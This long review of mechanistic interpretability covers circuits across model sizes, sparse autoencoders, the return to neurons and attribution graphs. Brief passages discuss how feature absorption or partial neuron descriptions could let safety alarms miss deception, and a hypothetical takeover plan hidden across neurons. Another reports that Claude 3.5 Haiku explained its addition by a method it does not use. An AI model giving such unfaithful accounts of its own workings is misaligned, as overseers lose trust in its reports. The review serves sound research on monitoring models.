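Name completion has since become a standard test, which *MIB* also uses, so researchers can compare newer models with GPT-2. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) covers three sizes of GPT-2 and one model each from the LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families. In all six, reversing the activations within a small subspace at the end of the sentence reversed the answer. Reversing them along a single direction worked only partly in GPT-2 small and failed in the other five.

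The models differed in where they stored the information. The study scores them on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Removing a small subspace at the second "John" lowered GPT-2 small's score to 0.52, but the other five models still scored 0.76 to 0.88. Removing the smallest subspaces brought those five near chance only when it was done at both the second "John" and the end of the sentence. For some of them, removing a larger subspace at one position was enough. A researcher who relied on GPT-2 small would underestimate this redundancy, but it already appears in GPT-2 medium, so finding it doesn't require a very large model.

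Small changes to the task can also affect whether an explanation holds. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) looks for name circuits in Qwen2.5-7B and tests them on other wordings. In one set of results, a circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.93 on those sentences and 0.63 on sentences with three. A small model's circuit may still help in finding one in a larger model. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses small models' circuits to predict those of larger models in two families, with partial success across six tasks. Some of the predicted circuits were more faithful than those found by scoring the larger model's components directly.

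Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, disputes the assumption that circuits become harder to isolate as models grow. The table shows how many heads he had to ablate to cause 80 percent damage on three tasks.

| Model | Completing names | Continuing repeated sequences | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no circuit found | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
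| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped-query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia does not. In this design, disabling one shared part affects several heads. If he is right, many large models may be easier to study than their size suggests.

These numbers are not yet enough to establish that. In the two larger Qwen models, the critical head for both names and facts is in the first layer. Disabling a shared part there could corrupt the input to everything that follows, so the model could fail even if the head contained no circuit for either task. Measuring how much the model's performance drops on unrelated text would help distinguish these explanations. The preprint is also inconsistent about recall in the smallest Qwen model, giving the number of ablations as eight in one place and one in another.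 Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe as well as attention.

Other comparisons between model sizes are confounded in similar ways. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that two of its measures, the size of a circuit and the share of its connections that are universal, have a correlation of 0.96 when all five models are pooled, but an average correlation of 0.01 within individual models. Larger models also differ in their number of layers, their skill at the task and their redundancy, and five models are too few to separate these effects. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) points out that it isn't obvious what it means for two models to have the same circuit. To isolate the effect of grouped-query attention, Venkatesh suggests training matched models with and without it and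 comparing their circuits.

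## Decomposing large models: sparse autoencoders and single neurons

Lieberum and colleagues traced multiple-choice answers through Chinchilla by treating each MLP as one unit, although a single MLP in that model has tens of thousands of neurons. MLPs hold most of a transformer's parameters, so an account of a large model has to explain what happens inside them. Researchers disagree about whether to study individual neurons or the parts that a sparse autoencoder learns from the model's activations. Most of the field moved from neurons to sparse autoencoders in 2023, and some researchers now argue that the move was unnecessary.

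### An attempt to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL

In 2023 Steven Bills, Nick Cammarata and other OpenAI researchers tried to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, they describe a procedure with three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages of text marked with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation such as "references to films".
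2. Using only that explanation, GPT-4 predicts the neuron's activation on each token of other passages.
3. The correlation between the predicted and the real activations is the explanation's score.

A score of 0.7 means the explanation accounts for about half of the variation, since 0.7² is 0.49. Only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 percent, scored higher when the tests included passages that strongly activated the neuron. On random passages alone, 732 did.

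A low score is hard to interpret. The neuron may have no short description, it may have one that GPT-4 missed, or GPT-4 may have written a good description and then made bad predictions from it. But many researchers already thought the neurons themselves were the problem. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) chose not to use neurons as the unit of analysis, citing one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If superposition caused such mixed responses, better descriptions wouldn't help, and researchers needed a different unit.

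### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes a vector of activations x, such as the residual stream at one token, and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It first computes how active each entry in the dictionary, or latent, should be. It then adds up the active latents' directions:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Here fᵢ is the activation of latent i, dᵢ is its direction, with length 1, and x̂ is the reconstruction. W_enc, b_enc, b and all the directions are learned. The dictionary usually has many more latents than x has numbers. In the basic version, training minimises this quantity:

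|x − x̂|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes active latents, so most of them stay at zero for any given token. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. A popular variant keeps only the k most active latents for each token, which makes the second term unnecessary.

This objective doesn't depend on what the latents mean, but researchers hope that the directions that reconstruct activations most sparsely are also the features the model uses. They label the latents much as Bills and his co-authors labelled neurons, by showing a language model the passages that activate each latent most. They often test the labels more simply, by checking whether another language model can use a label to pick out the passages that activate its latent. Amplifying or suppressing a latent then shows how it affects the output.

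### Dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

Anthropic trained its first dictionaries on a one-layer model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Adly Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and also to pictures of it, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Its closest neighbours in the dictionary included latents for Alcatraz and the film *Vertigo*. When the researchers amplified the Golden Gate latent enough, Claude described itself as the bridge.

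The same work contains perhaps the best evidence that sparse autoencoders find concepts that single neurons do not represent. For 82 percent of the latents, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent's activation. But the residual stream is a sum of contributions from many neurons, so concepts in it could lack a matching neuron even if every neuron had one clear meaning.

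The dictionaries were far from complete. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of them in the largest dictionary. About 65 percent of that dictionary's latents were never active in a test on 10 million tokens. Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) reported that the researchers had no estimate of how many features the model contained and thought that finding them all might take more computing power than training the model had.

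At about the same time, OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4. In *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and his co-authors measured how much the autoencoder missed by replacing GPT-4's activations at one layer with the autoencoder's reconstruction and running the rest of the model as usual. This raised GPT-4's prediction error to that of a model trained with 10 percent as much computing power.

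By a more common measure, the same autoencoder recovered 98.2 percent of the loss. The two figures are compatible because the second uses a very weak baseline, the model's loss when the layer's activations are set to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model normally has a loss of 2.0, that zeroing the activations raises it to 12.0, and that using the reconstruction gives 2.2. The reconstruction has recovered 9.8 of the 10 points, or 98 percent. But language models improve so slowly with added computing power that the remaining 0.2 could represent most of the computing power used in training.

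Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that the best autoencoders of the time typically degraded a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. This estimate was for an autoencoder at one layer, and tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several. Leo Gao basically agreed, adding that besides accuracy, researchers should measure how well they could explain individual latents. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought converting the degradation to computing power was difficult to do properly, though he too said that nobody really knew how to evaluate an autoencoder.

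### Newer and larger releases

Public dictionaries now cover many open-weight models. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, has autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To produce it, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion autoencoder parameters. The first Gemma Scope, released in 2024, required about 20 petabytes and over a fifth of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

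The website Neuronpedia hosts Qwen-Scope, which the Chinese company Alibaba released in May 2026. Qwen-Scope's dictionaries include one labelled 64k for layer 15 of Qwen3.5-9B. Other dictionaries on Neuronpedia cover Gemma 4, Olmo 3 32B, gpt-oss and Llama 3.3 70B. *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, presents two open autoencoders for a larger model, DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters.

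A larger model doesn't always get a larger dictionary, probably because of the computing resources required. Each latent needs one vector to detect it and another to write it back. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-70B has 8,192 numbers, so 34 million latents would take about 560 billion parameters. That is eight times as many as the model itself has, for just one of its 80 layers. Storing the residual stream after each of the 80 layers, at two bytes per number, would also take 1.3 megabytes per token, or 1.3 petabytes for a billion tokens.

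Leo Gao and his co-authors also compared GPT-style models of different sizes. With the number of active latents fixed, larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error, and adding latents reduced their error more slowly. A dictionary that works well for a small model is therefore weak evidence that one of the same size would work well for a frontier model.

### Splitting and absorption

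A larger dictionary adds features that a smaller one lacks and also divides existing features into several, which researchers call feature splitting. The Claude dictionary with 1 million latents had one latent for San Francisco, the next size up had two, and the largest had eleven. This helps researchers who want finer detail, but the number of features they find depends on the dictionary size they chose, so it doesn't show how many features the model has.

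Feature absorption is more troublesome. David Chanin and colleagues named it in *A Is for Absorption* (2024), where they looked for latents that respond to words beginning with a given letter. A latent for words beginning with S might respond to nearly all of them but not to "short", because a latent specific to that word responds instead.

The training objective rewards this. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" as a direction s and the word "short" as a perpendicular direction t, both of length 1, so that its activation for "short" is s + t. The autoencoder can reconstruct this exactly in either of two ways:

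| Latents used | Activations | Sparsity cost |
|---|---|---|
| One for s and one for t | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
| One for s + t, rescaled to length 1 | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The single latent incurs a smaller sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The latent for words beginning with S then does not need to activate on "short", even though the model's own representation of the word still includes s. Someone who tested the S latent on a sample of words would probably conclude that it worked. Similarly, if a dictionary had one latent for deceptive statements and another for a common type of deception, an alarm based on the general latent would miss that type.

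Changing the dictionary's size or sparsity didn't eliminate absorption in Chanin and colleagues' tests. The Matryoshka autoencoder reduces absorption by training nested dictionaries together. A small group of latents has to reconstruct the activations without the rest, so the reconstruction gets worse if a general latent fails to activate on inputs covered by a more specific latent outside the group. Google DeepMind adopted this design for Gemma Scope 2.

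### Errors, random seeds and random models

The part of an activation that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct has structure and affects the model's predictions. Wes Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing GPT-2 small's activations with reconstructions changed its predictions two to four times as much as adding random errors of the same size. In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels and colleagues could predict about half of the error vector from the original activation with a linear formula. Errors with this much structure may well contain features that the dictionary lacks. Larger dictionaries had smaller errors overall, but the passages of text they reconstructed poorly were mostly the same as for smaller ones.

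The dictionary also depends on chance. For *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, starting from different random numbers. When each dictionary had 131,000 latents, only about 30 percent of the latents in one had a counterpart in another. The unmatched latents may still be real features, since a dictionary too small to hold every feature could contain a different selection each time. But researchers can't treat one dictionary as a list of the model's parts.

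A more basic doubt concerns the tests themselves. Researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers, so the models had learned nothing. In many settings, the latents' labels and the reconstructions scored about as well as those for trained models. The structure already present in text could explain this result. A random network may preserve much of that structure, so an autoencoder can find a latent for the word "golf" in a model with no knowledge of golf. Some latents from trained models clearly did reflect learned computation, but the usual average scores couldn't distinguish trained models from random ones. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary has captured what a model learned.

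The effect of scale on these defects depends on whether the dictionary or the model is getting larger. Splitting increases with dictionary size almost by definition, and absorption usually gets worse too. *SAEBench* (Karvonen et al., 2025) found that the advantage of Matryoshka autoencoders on tests of this kind grew with dictionary size. There is less evidence on model size. Larger models need larger dictionaries that take more compute to train, and the larger dictionaries indirectly make splitting and absorption more likely. The results on random weights held across a wide range of Pythia sizes, and there is no good evidence that disagreement between seeds is worse in larger models.

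### The return to neurons

In October 2026 Cammarata, who had worked on the GPT-2 XL project and had since moved to Goodfire, reversed his earlier view. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues as a working hypothesis that neurons were understandable all along and that the field misread the evidence to the contrary.

His best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014. The neuron responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as a clear case of polysemanticity. Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames and the corner of a pool table, while round shapes suppress it. According to HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, he revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which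 share the V shape.

People can find a common theme in almost any set of pictures after the fact, so the response to new V shapes and the suppression by round shapes are more persuasive than the theme itself. Cammarata's other evidence from InceptionV1 is more systematic. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent were in versions he trained with ordinary improvements to the architecture, the same amount of data and no change in size. He also varied the network's size 300-fold. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while the larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. In the toy experiments on superposition, by contrast, networks without enough room stored unrelated features on top of each other.

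He attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron takes on functions related to its original one during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training might think it detected an arbitrary mixture.

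Cammarata's main evidence for large language models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in this model are gated, so each can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it, and he counts these two "poles" separately. He estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main function, often with minor related ones, another 7 percent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models as large as Kimi K3.

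If 90 percent of poles had one main job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, only 81 percent of neurons would have one main job at both poles, and those two jobs could differ. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles, so the remaining 2 to 4 percent comes to between 65,000 and 130,000 poles that nobody understands.

Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata also went back to GPT-2 XL, where he had once managed to explain only 1.7 percent of neurons. With modern AI tools, he found one main meaning for about 70 percent of a random sample of 500. The sample is large enough to give a margin of error of about 4 points, but the two percentages measure different things. A neuron counted toward the 70 percent if it had one main meaning, while the 1.7 percent included only neurons with an explanation that predicted at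 least half of the variation in their activations, including weak ones. A neuron for the name "Trump" that also responds weakly to related people could easily meet the first standard and fail the second. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, likewise warns that the jump from 1.7 to 90 percent is not a like-for-like comparison. The 90 percent figure also comes from a different model.

### Predicting what a neuron does

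Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relies less on judgements about meaning. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. The team first tested how many neurons matter at once. For every token, they kept the strongest 7.8 percent of activations among the selected experts' neurons and set the rest to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9 percent.

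Bushnaq's warning about small changes in loss applies here too. In OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, loss was roughly proportional to computing power raised to the power of −0.05. By that formula, a 2.9 percent rise in loss is equivalent to training the model with a little over half the computing power, and newer formulas would probably give a smaller fraction. That is a substantial loss of ability, but much smaller than the one OpenAI measured with GPT-4's autoencoder, even though that autoencoder replaced activations at only one layer. The models and methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but the results favour neurons.

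Tigges and colleagues next looked at which components activate each neuron and which later components use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. A neuron that responded to two topics but had the same role in both would have one mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron for Colorado, for example, had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Some neurons, however, were polysemantic.

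They then used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons and tested the descriptions in several ways. A judge model could use a description to distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text 95 percent of the time. This is fairly easy, because hardly any random text concerns the neuron's topic. A description as vague as "something about American states" might be enough to pick out passages that activate the Colorado neuron.

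The simulation test was harder. The researchers ablated a neuron, then replaced its strong activations with values that the judge predicted token by token from the description. These predictions repaired 73 percent of the damage that the best possible replacement could repair. If, say, ablation raised the loss by 10 units and the best possible replacement lowered it by 8, the predictions would lower it by about 5.8. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a description that merely fits past examples.

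In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions by looking at what neurons contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The texts that activate it seem unrelated, but it makes the same contribution each time. They found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent of sampled cases or fewer. Facts were still spread across neurons, so making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them, although most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

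Neurons have clear advantages over the latents of a sparse autoencoder. They are part of the model, so researchers can use them without training a dictionary or adding reconstruction error, and everyone studying the same model has the same set of neurons. Arora and colleagues have also shown that neurons are adequate for tracing circuits, and that about a hundred of them are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject.

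### What counts as one job

Neel Nanda was less impressed by the essay. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* quotes him calling it interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of the examples still look polysemantic to him. Leo Gao apparently had a similar reaction. thezvi quotes another researcher, Evžen Wybitul, as saying that people outside the field were excited about the essay, while interpretability researchers, including Gao, thought it was merely fine.

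Part of this disagreement is about words. One person can describe the "do it yourself" neuron as having three jobs and another as having one job with offshoots, even if they agree about when it activates. Cammarata concedes in the essay that his percentages depend on how he treats weak activations and on what counts as one thing. He doesn't think the exact number matters much, and cares more about why several things share a neuron. If they share it because they are related, a researcher who knows one of them has a good chance of finding the others, but if the mixture is arbitrary, there is no way to guess what is missing.

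For anyone monitoring a model, though, the offshoots matter whatever their origin. An alarm on the "do it yourself" neuron would go off for the letters "iy". A description of only a neuron's main function would also miss the rare cases in which the neuron did something else, and safety researchers often care about those cases.

Nanda's other objection, as Hindustan Times explains it, is that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the article's deliberately absurd example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world whenever it was active at the same time as a neuron for socks. Describing either neuron alone would not reveal this. The same objection applies to sparse autoencoders, because their latents can also combine and their reconstructions contain errors.

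Cammarata's answer in the essay is to study the whole network. Each neuron researchers understand limits what the neurons connected to it could be doing, so he expects the work to get easier as it proceeds. He also reports that neurons in larger models are more specialised, which makes them easier to recognise. On this view, explaining the entire model may be easier than searching it for something as vague as deception. He calls the most optimistic version of this claim highly speculative. Tigges and colleagues' tests of single neurons support its more modest parts, but don't show that anyone can combine millions of descriptions into an account of what a model will do.

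Goodfire sells interpretability work, so it has a financial interest in the claim that large models are easy to understand. IBTimes UK reports that investors valued the company at $1.25 billion in February 2026. But Goodfire built an earlier product on the opposite approach, using sparse autoencoders for Llama 3, so the essay isn't simply a defence of what the company was already selling. Shone and Dunlap's results are useful here because they worked at Anthropic and used different tests.

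### More neurons per token in larger models

The sparsity result in the Goodfire paper comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an anonymous and unreviewed study, extended it to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons must stay active on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 percent. The table shows the results for the four families of dense models (those that are not mixtures of experts).

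| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

In every family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold. Even if each neuron in a large model is easier to describe, a complete explanation of one prediction has to include many more of them. This doesn't rule out small circuits for particular tasks, since most of those neurons may have little to do with any one feature of the output.

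inneratom-ai also found that the 7.8 percent figure for Goodfire's model leaves out the expert that processes every token, which the researchers had not touched. Counting that expert's neurons, the model kept about 18 percent. When the study ranked all the active neurons together, though, it needed only 12 percent to meet the same limit. That is still fewer than in any of the Gemma models.

In mixture-of-experts models, a router sorts tokens among the experts before their neurons receive them, so a neuron may seem to respond to one narrow topic because it receives nothing else. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router in two such models, the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends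 much less on the token's identity.

### Parts that neurons leave out

Even if every neuron had one clear function, researchers would still need units for the rest of the transformer. The residual stream has no neurons, and it has far fewer dimensions than the MLPs that write to it. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) argues that models probably compress features into overlapping directions in the residual stream but not in MLP neurons. She reasons that compression is more necessary in the stream, and that overlap everywhere would create too much interference. If she is right, sparse autoencoders remain a reasonable tool for the residual stream, even though neurons are the better units inside MLPs. Attention heads, some of which are polysemantic, need a separate solution.

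Parameter decomposition is an attempt to find one method for all of these parts. Instead of dividing up a model's activations, researchers divide its weights. In the version that Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey published in 2025, they write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece of the weight matrix detects one direction, v, and writes another, u. Training makes the pieces add up to the original matrix while minimizing how many are needed on any given input. To check that the others are unnecessary, the method removes random amounts of them and measures whether the output changes. The pieces can come from attention heads as well as MLPs. Because they have to add up to the model's weights, there should be little of the leftover error that autoencoders produce.

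The main limitation so far is size. Most early work used toy models. Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs extended the method to GPT-2 small in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) and found pieces for concepts such as golf and basketball. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters and appears to be among the largest language models decomposed this way, but Qwen3-32B is more than 250 times larger. Still, Linsefors cites a result from VPD, a newer version of the method from Goodfire, as one of her reasons for doubting superposition in neurons. In that result, a model's MLPs had fewer active pieces than neurons. A model that packed extra features into its neurons would presumably need more pieces than neurons.

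## Case studies of single answers: attribution graphs

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method for tracing how a model's parts combine to produce a particular answer. Even a complete list of the parts, with a correct description of each, would not show this. For each prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced which others in producing one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed, lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

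### From a prompt to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues get around the non-linearity of the MLPs by training a substitute called a transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a few directions from a large dictionary, but it uses them to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. Ameisen and colleagues call the dictionary's entries features.

In their version, the cross-layer transcoder, each feature detects a direction in the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted output of the MLP there and in every later layer. With xᵏ for the residual stream at layer k and aᵏ for the feature activations there, the calculation is:

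aᵏ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xᵏ)

predicted MLP output at layer n = D₁,ₙ a¹ + D₂,ₙ a² + … + Dₙ,ₙ aⁿ

The matrices E and D are learned, and JumpReLU sets any activation below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both errors and active features.

Connecting layers in this way makes the graphs shorter. A model can carry one concept through many layers, and *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) explains that separate transcoders for each layer would tend to learn it again at each one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. But the longer graph also contained Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforced each other, and the shorter graph doesn't show this loop. If the model uses the loop, the shorter graph misrepresents the mechanism,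 much as cross-layer transcoders did in the toy model of Boolean logic.

The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active on an average token. In a smaller research model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs with a transcoder of 10 million features. The most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. To explain one answer, they therefore build a corrected version of the substitute for that prompt alone:

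1. Run the original model and record its attention weights, its normalisation factors and the transcoder's error at each MLP.
2. Put the transcoder in place of the MLPs, hold the recorded attention weights and factors fixed, and add the errors back as separate terms.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one and to the output.
4. Prune the features and connections that have little influence on the output token.
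5. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles, mostly by hand.
6. Change the features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph.

After step 2, the error terms force the corrected version to give exactly the same output as the original model, so the matching output is not evidence that the two work the same way.

Step 3 is simple arithmetic, because everything non-linear between two features has been fixed or replaced. A feature's contribution is its activation multiplied by a weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 toward a "say Austin" feature, so it contributes 2. If a "capital" feature contributes 1.2 and an error term that nobody can interpret contributes 0.3, the total input to "say Austin" is 3.5.

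Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes, and the smaller graph explains about 20 percent less of the behaviour. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections often remain, so the researchers simplified the graphs further by hand to make the diagrams in the two papers.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might have memorised a link between the two cities, or it might identify the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

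When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the corresponding features for California. When they replaced the Texas features with these on the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento", which a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain.

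The experiment shows that the intermediate step influenced the answer. The graph also has a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

### Planning a rhyme

Asked for a rhyming couplet, Haiku followed "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected a model trained to predict one token at a time to improvise the line and pick a rhyme at the end.

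Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break made the model write a different line, ending in "habit". The planned word also affected the words leading up to it. The attribution graph for "like" contained the same "rabbit" features, and suppressing them changed the wording to suit "habit". Steering toward "green" changed the final word only when the researchers did it at the line break, which makes it less likely that the features simply promote a word wherever they are active.

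The researchers also injected "rabbit" or "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word in 70 percent of cases. One line about moonlight ended with "verdant green". The 70 percent figure measures how often the model could write toward a word chosen for it, not how often it plans unprompted. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

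### Adding 36 and 59

For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph has two main routes to the answer. One estimates that the sum is near 92. The other uses the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

The last-digit route depends on features for particular pairs, such as a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs this intermediate step. A feature adds up its inputs and activates if the total is high enough. Suppose one feature activated for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The pairs 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 contain the same four numbers in the same positions, so their two totals add up to the same amount, and at least one of them must be high enough to activate the feature too. A feature that responds only to sums of 5 therefore can't be built directly from separate features for each number.

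When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. But suppressing the 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6, and the researchers caution against reading too much into the exact numbers. The clearer result is that the estimate stayed mostly intact when they changed the last-digit features, and changing the features for the estimate did not affect the last-digit route.

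When asked how it got 95, Haiku said it added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. Lindsey and colleagues found that the graph for this conversation contained the same two routes as the graph for the bare sum. Haiku's account is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9, but it leaves out the route that estimates the sum. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, separately from learning to add.

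### How much weight a graph can bear

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is a rough judgement rather than a measured success rate. They published the cases that worked and describe them as existence proofs, so the three examples can't show how often Haiku plans or reasons in steps. They also acknowledge that even a successful graph captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

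The interventions make each case much more convincing, though they are not fully independent of the graphs. The researchers labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results. But they usually changed whole groups at once, and they tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. An intervention also holds activations at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically match the graph. A change in the model's answer, such as a change to "Sacramento", is better evidence than this agreement.

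Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. They also made the same changes in the original model and its substitute. The effects one layer later were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over the following layers, so a single link in a graph is more reliable than a long chain of links.

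### Why the model attended where it did

Attribution graphs hold the attention weights fixed, which makes the arithmetic possible but leaves those weights unexplained. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows only that "Sally" came from the earlier "Sally", not how the model found the right token. Researchers had already used induction heads to explain this step in two-layer models. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" for prompts like this one.

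Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of this gap, again in Haiku. They use sparse autoencoders to write the residual stream at each of two positions as a sum of features. An attention score multiplies the two streams together, so it becomes a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ (dᵢᵀ QᵀK dⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

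Here fᵢ and dᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the position that attends, and gⱼ and dⱼ are those of a feature at the position it attends to. If each position has 100 active features, there are 10,000 pairs, which the researchers rank by size.

In the Aunt Sally example, some heads gave more attention to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally" only in the attention calculations of the relevant heads, about 3 to 10 percent of the total. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts. Induction in Haiku therefore depends partly on meaning, whereas the simplest induction heads in toy models only match tokens.

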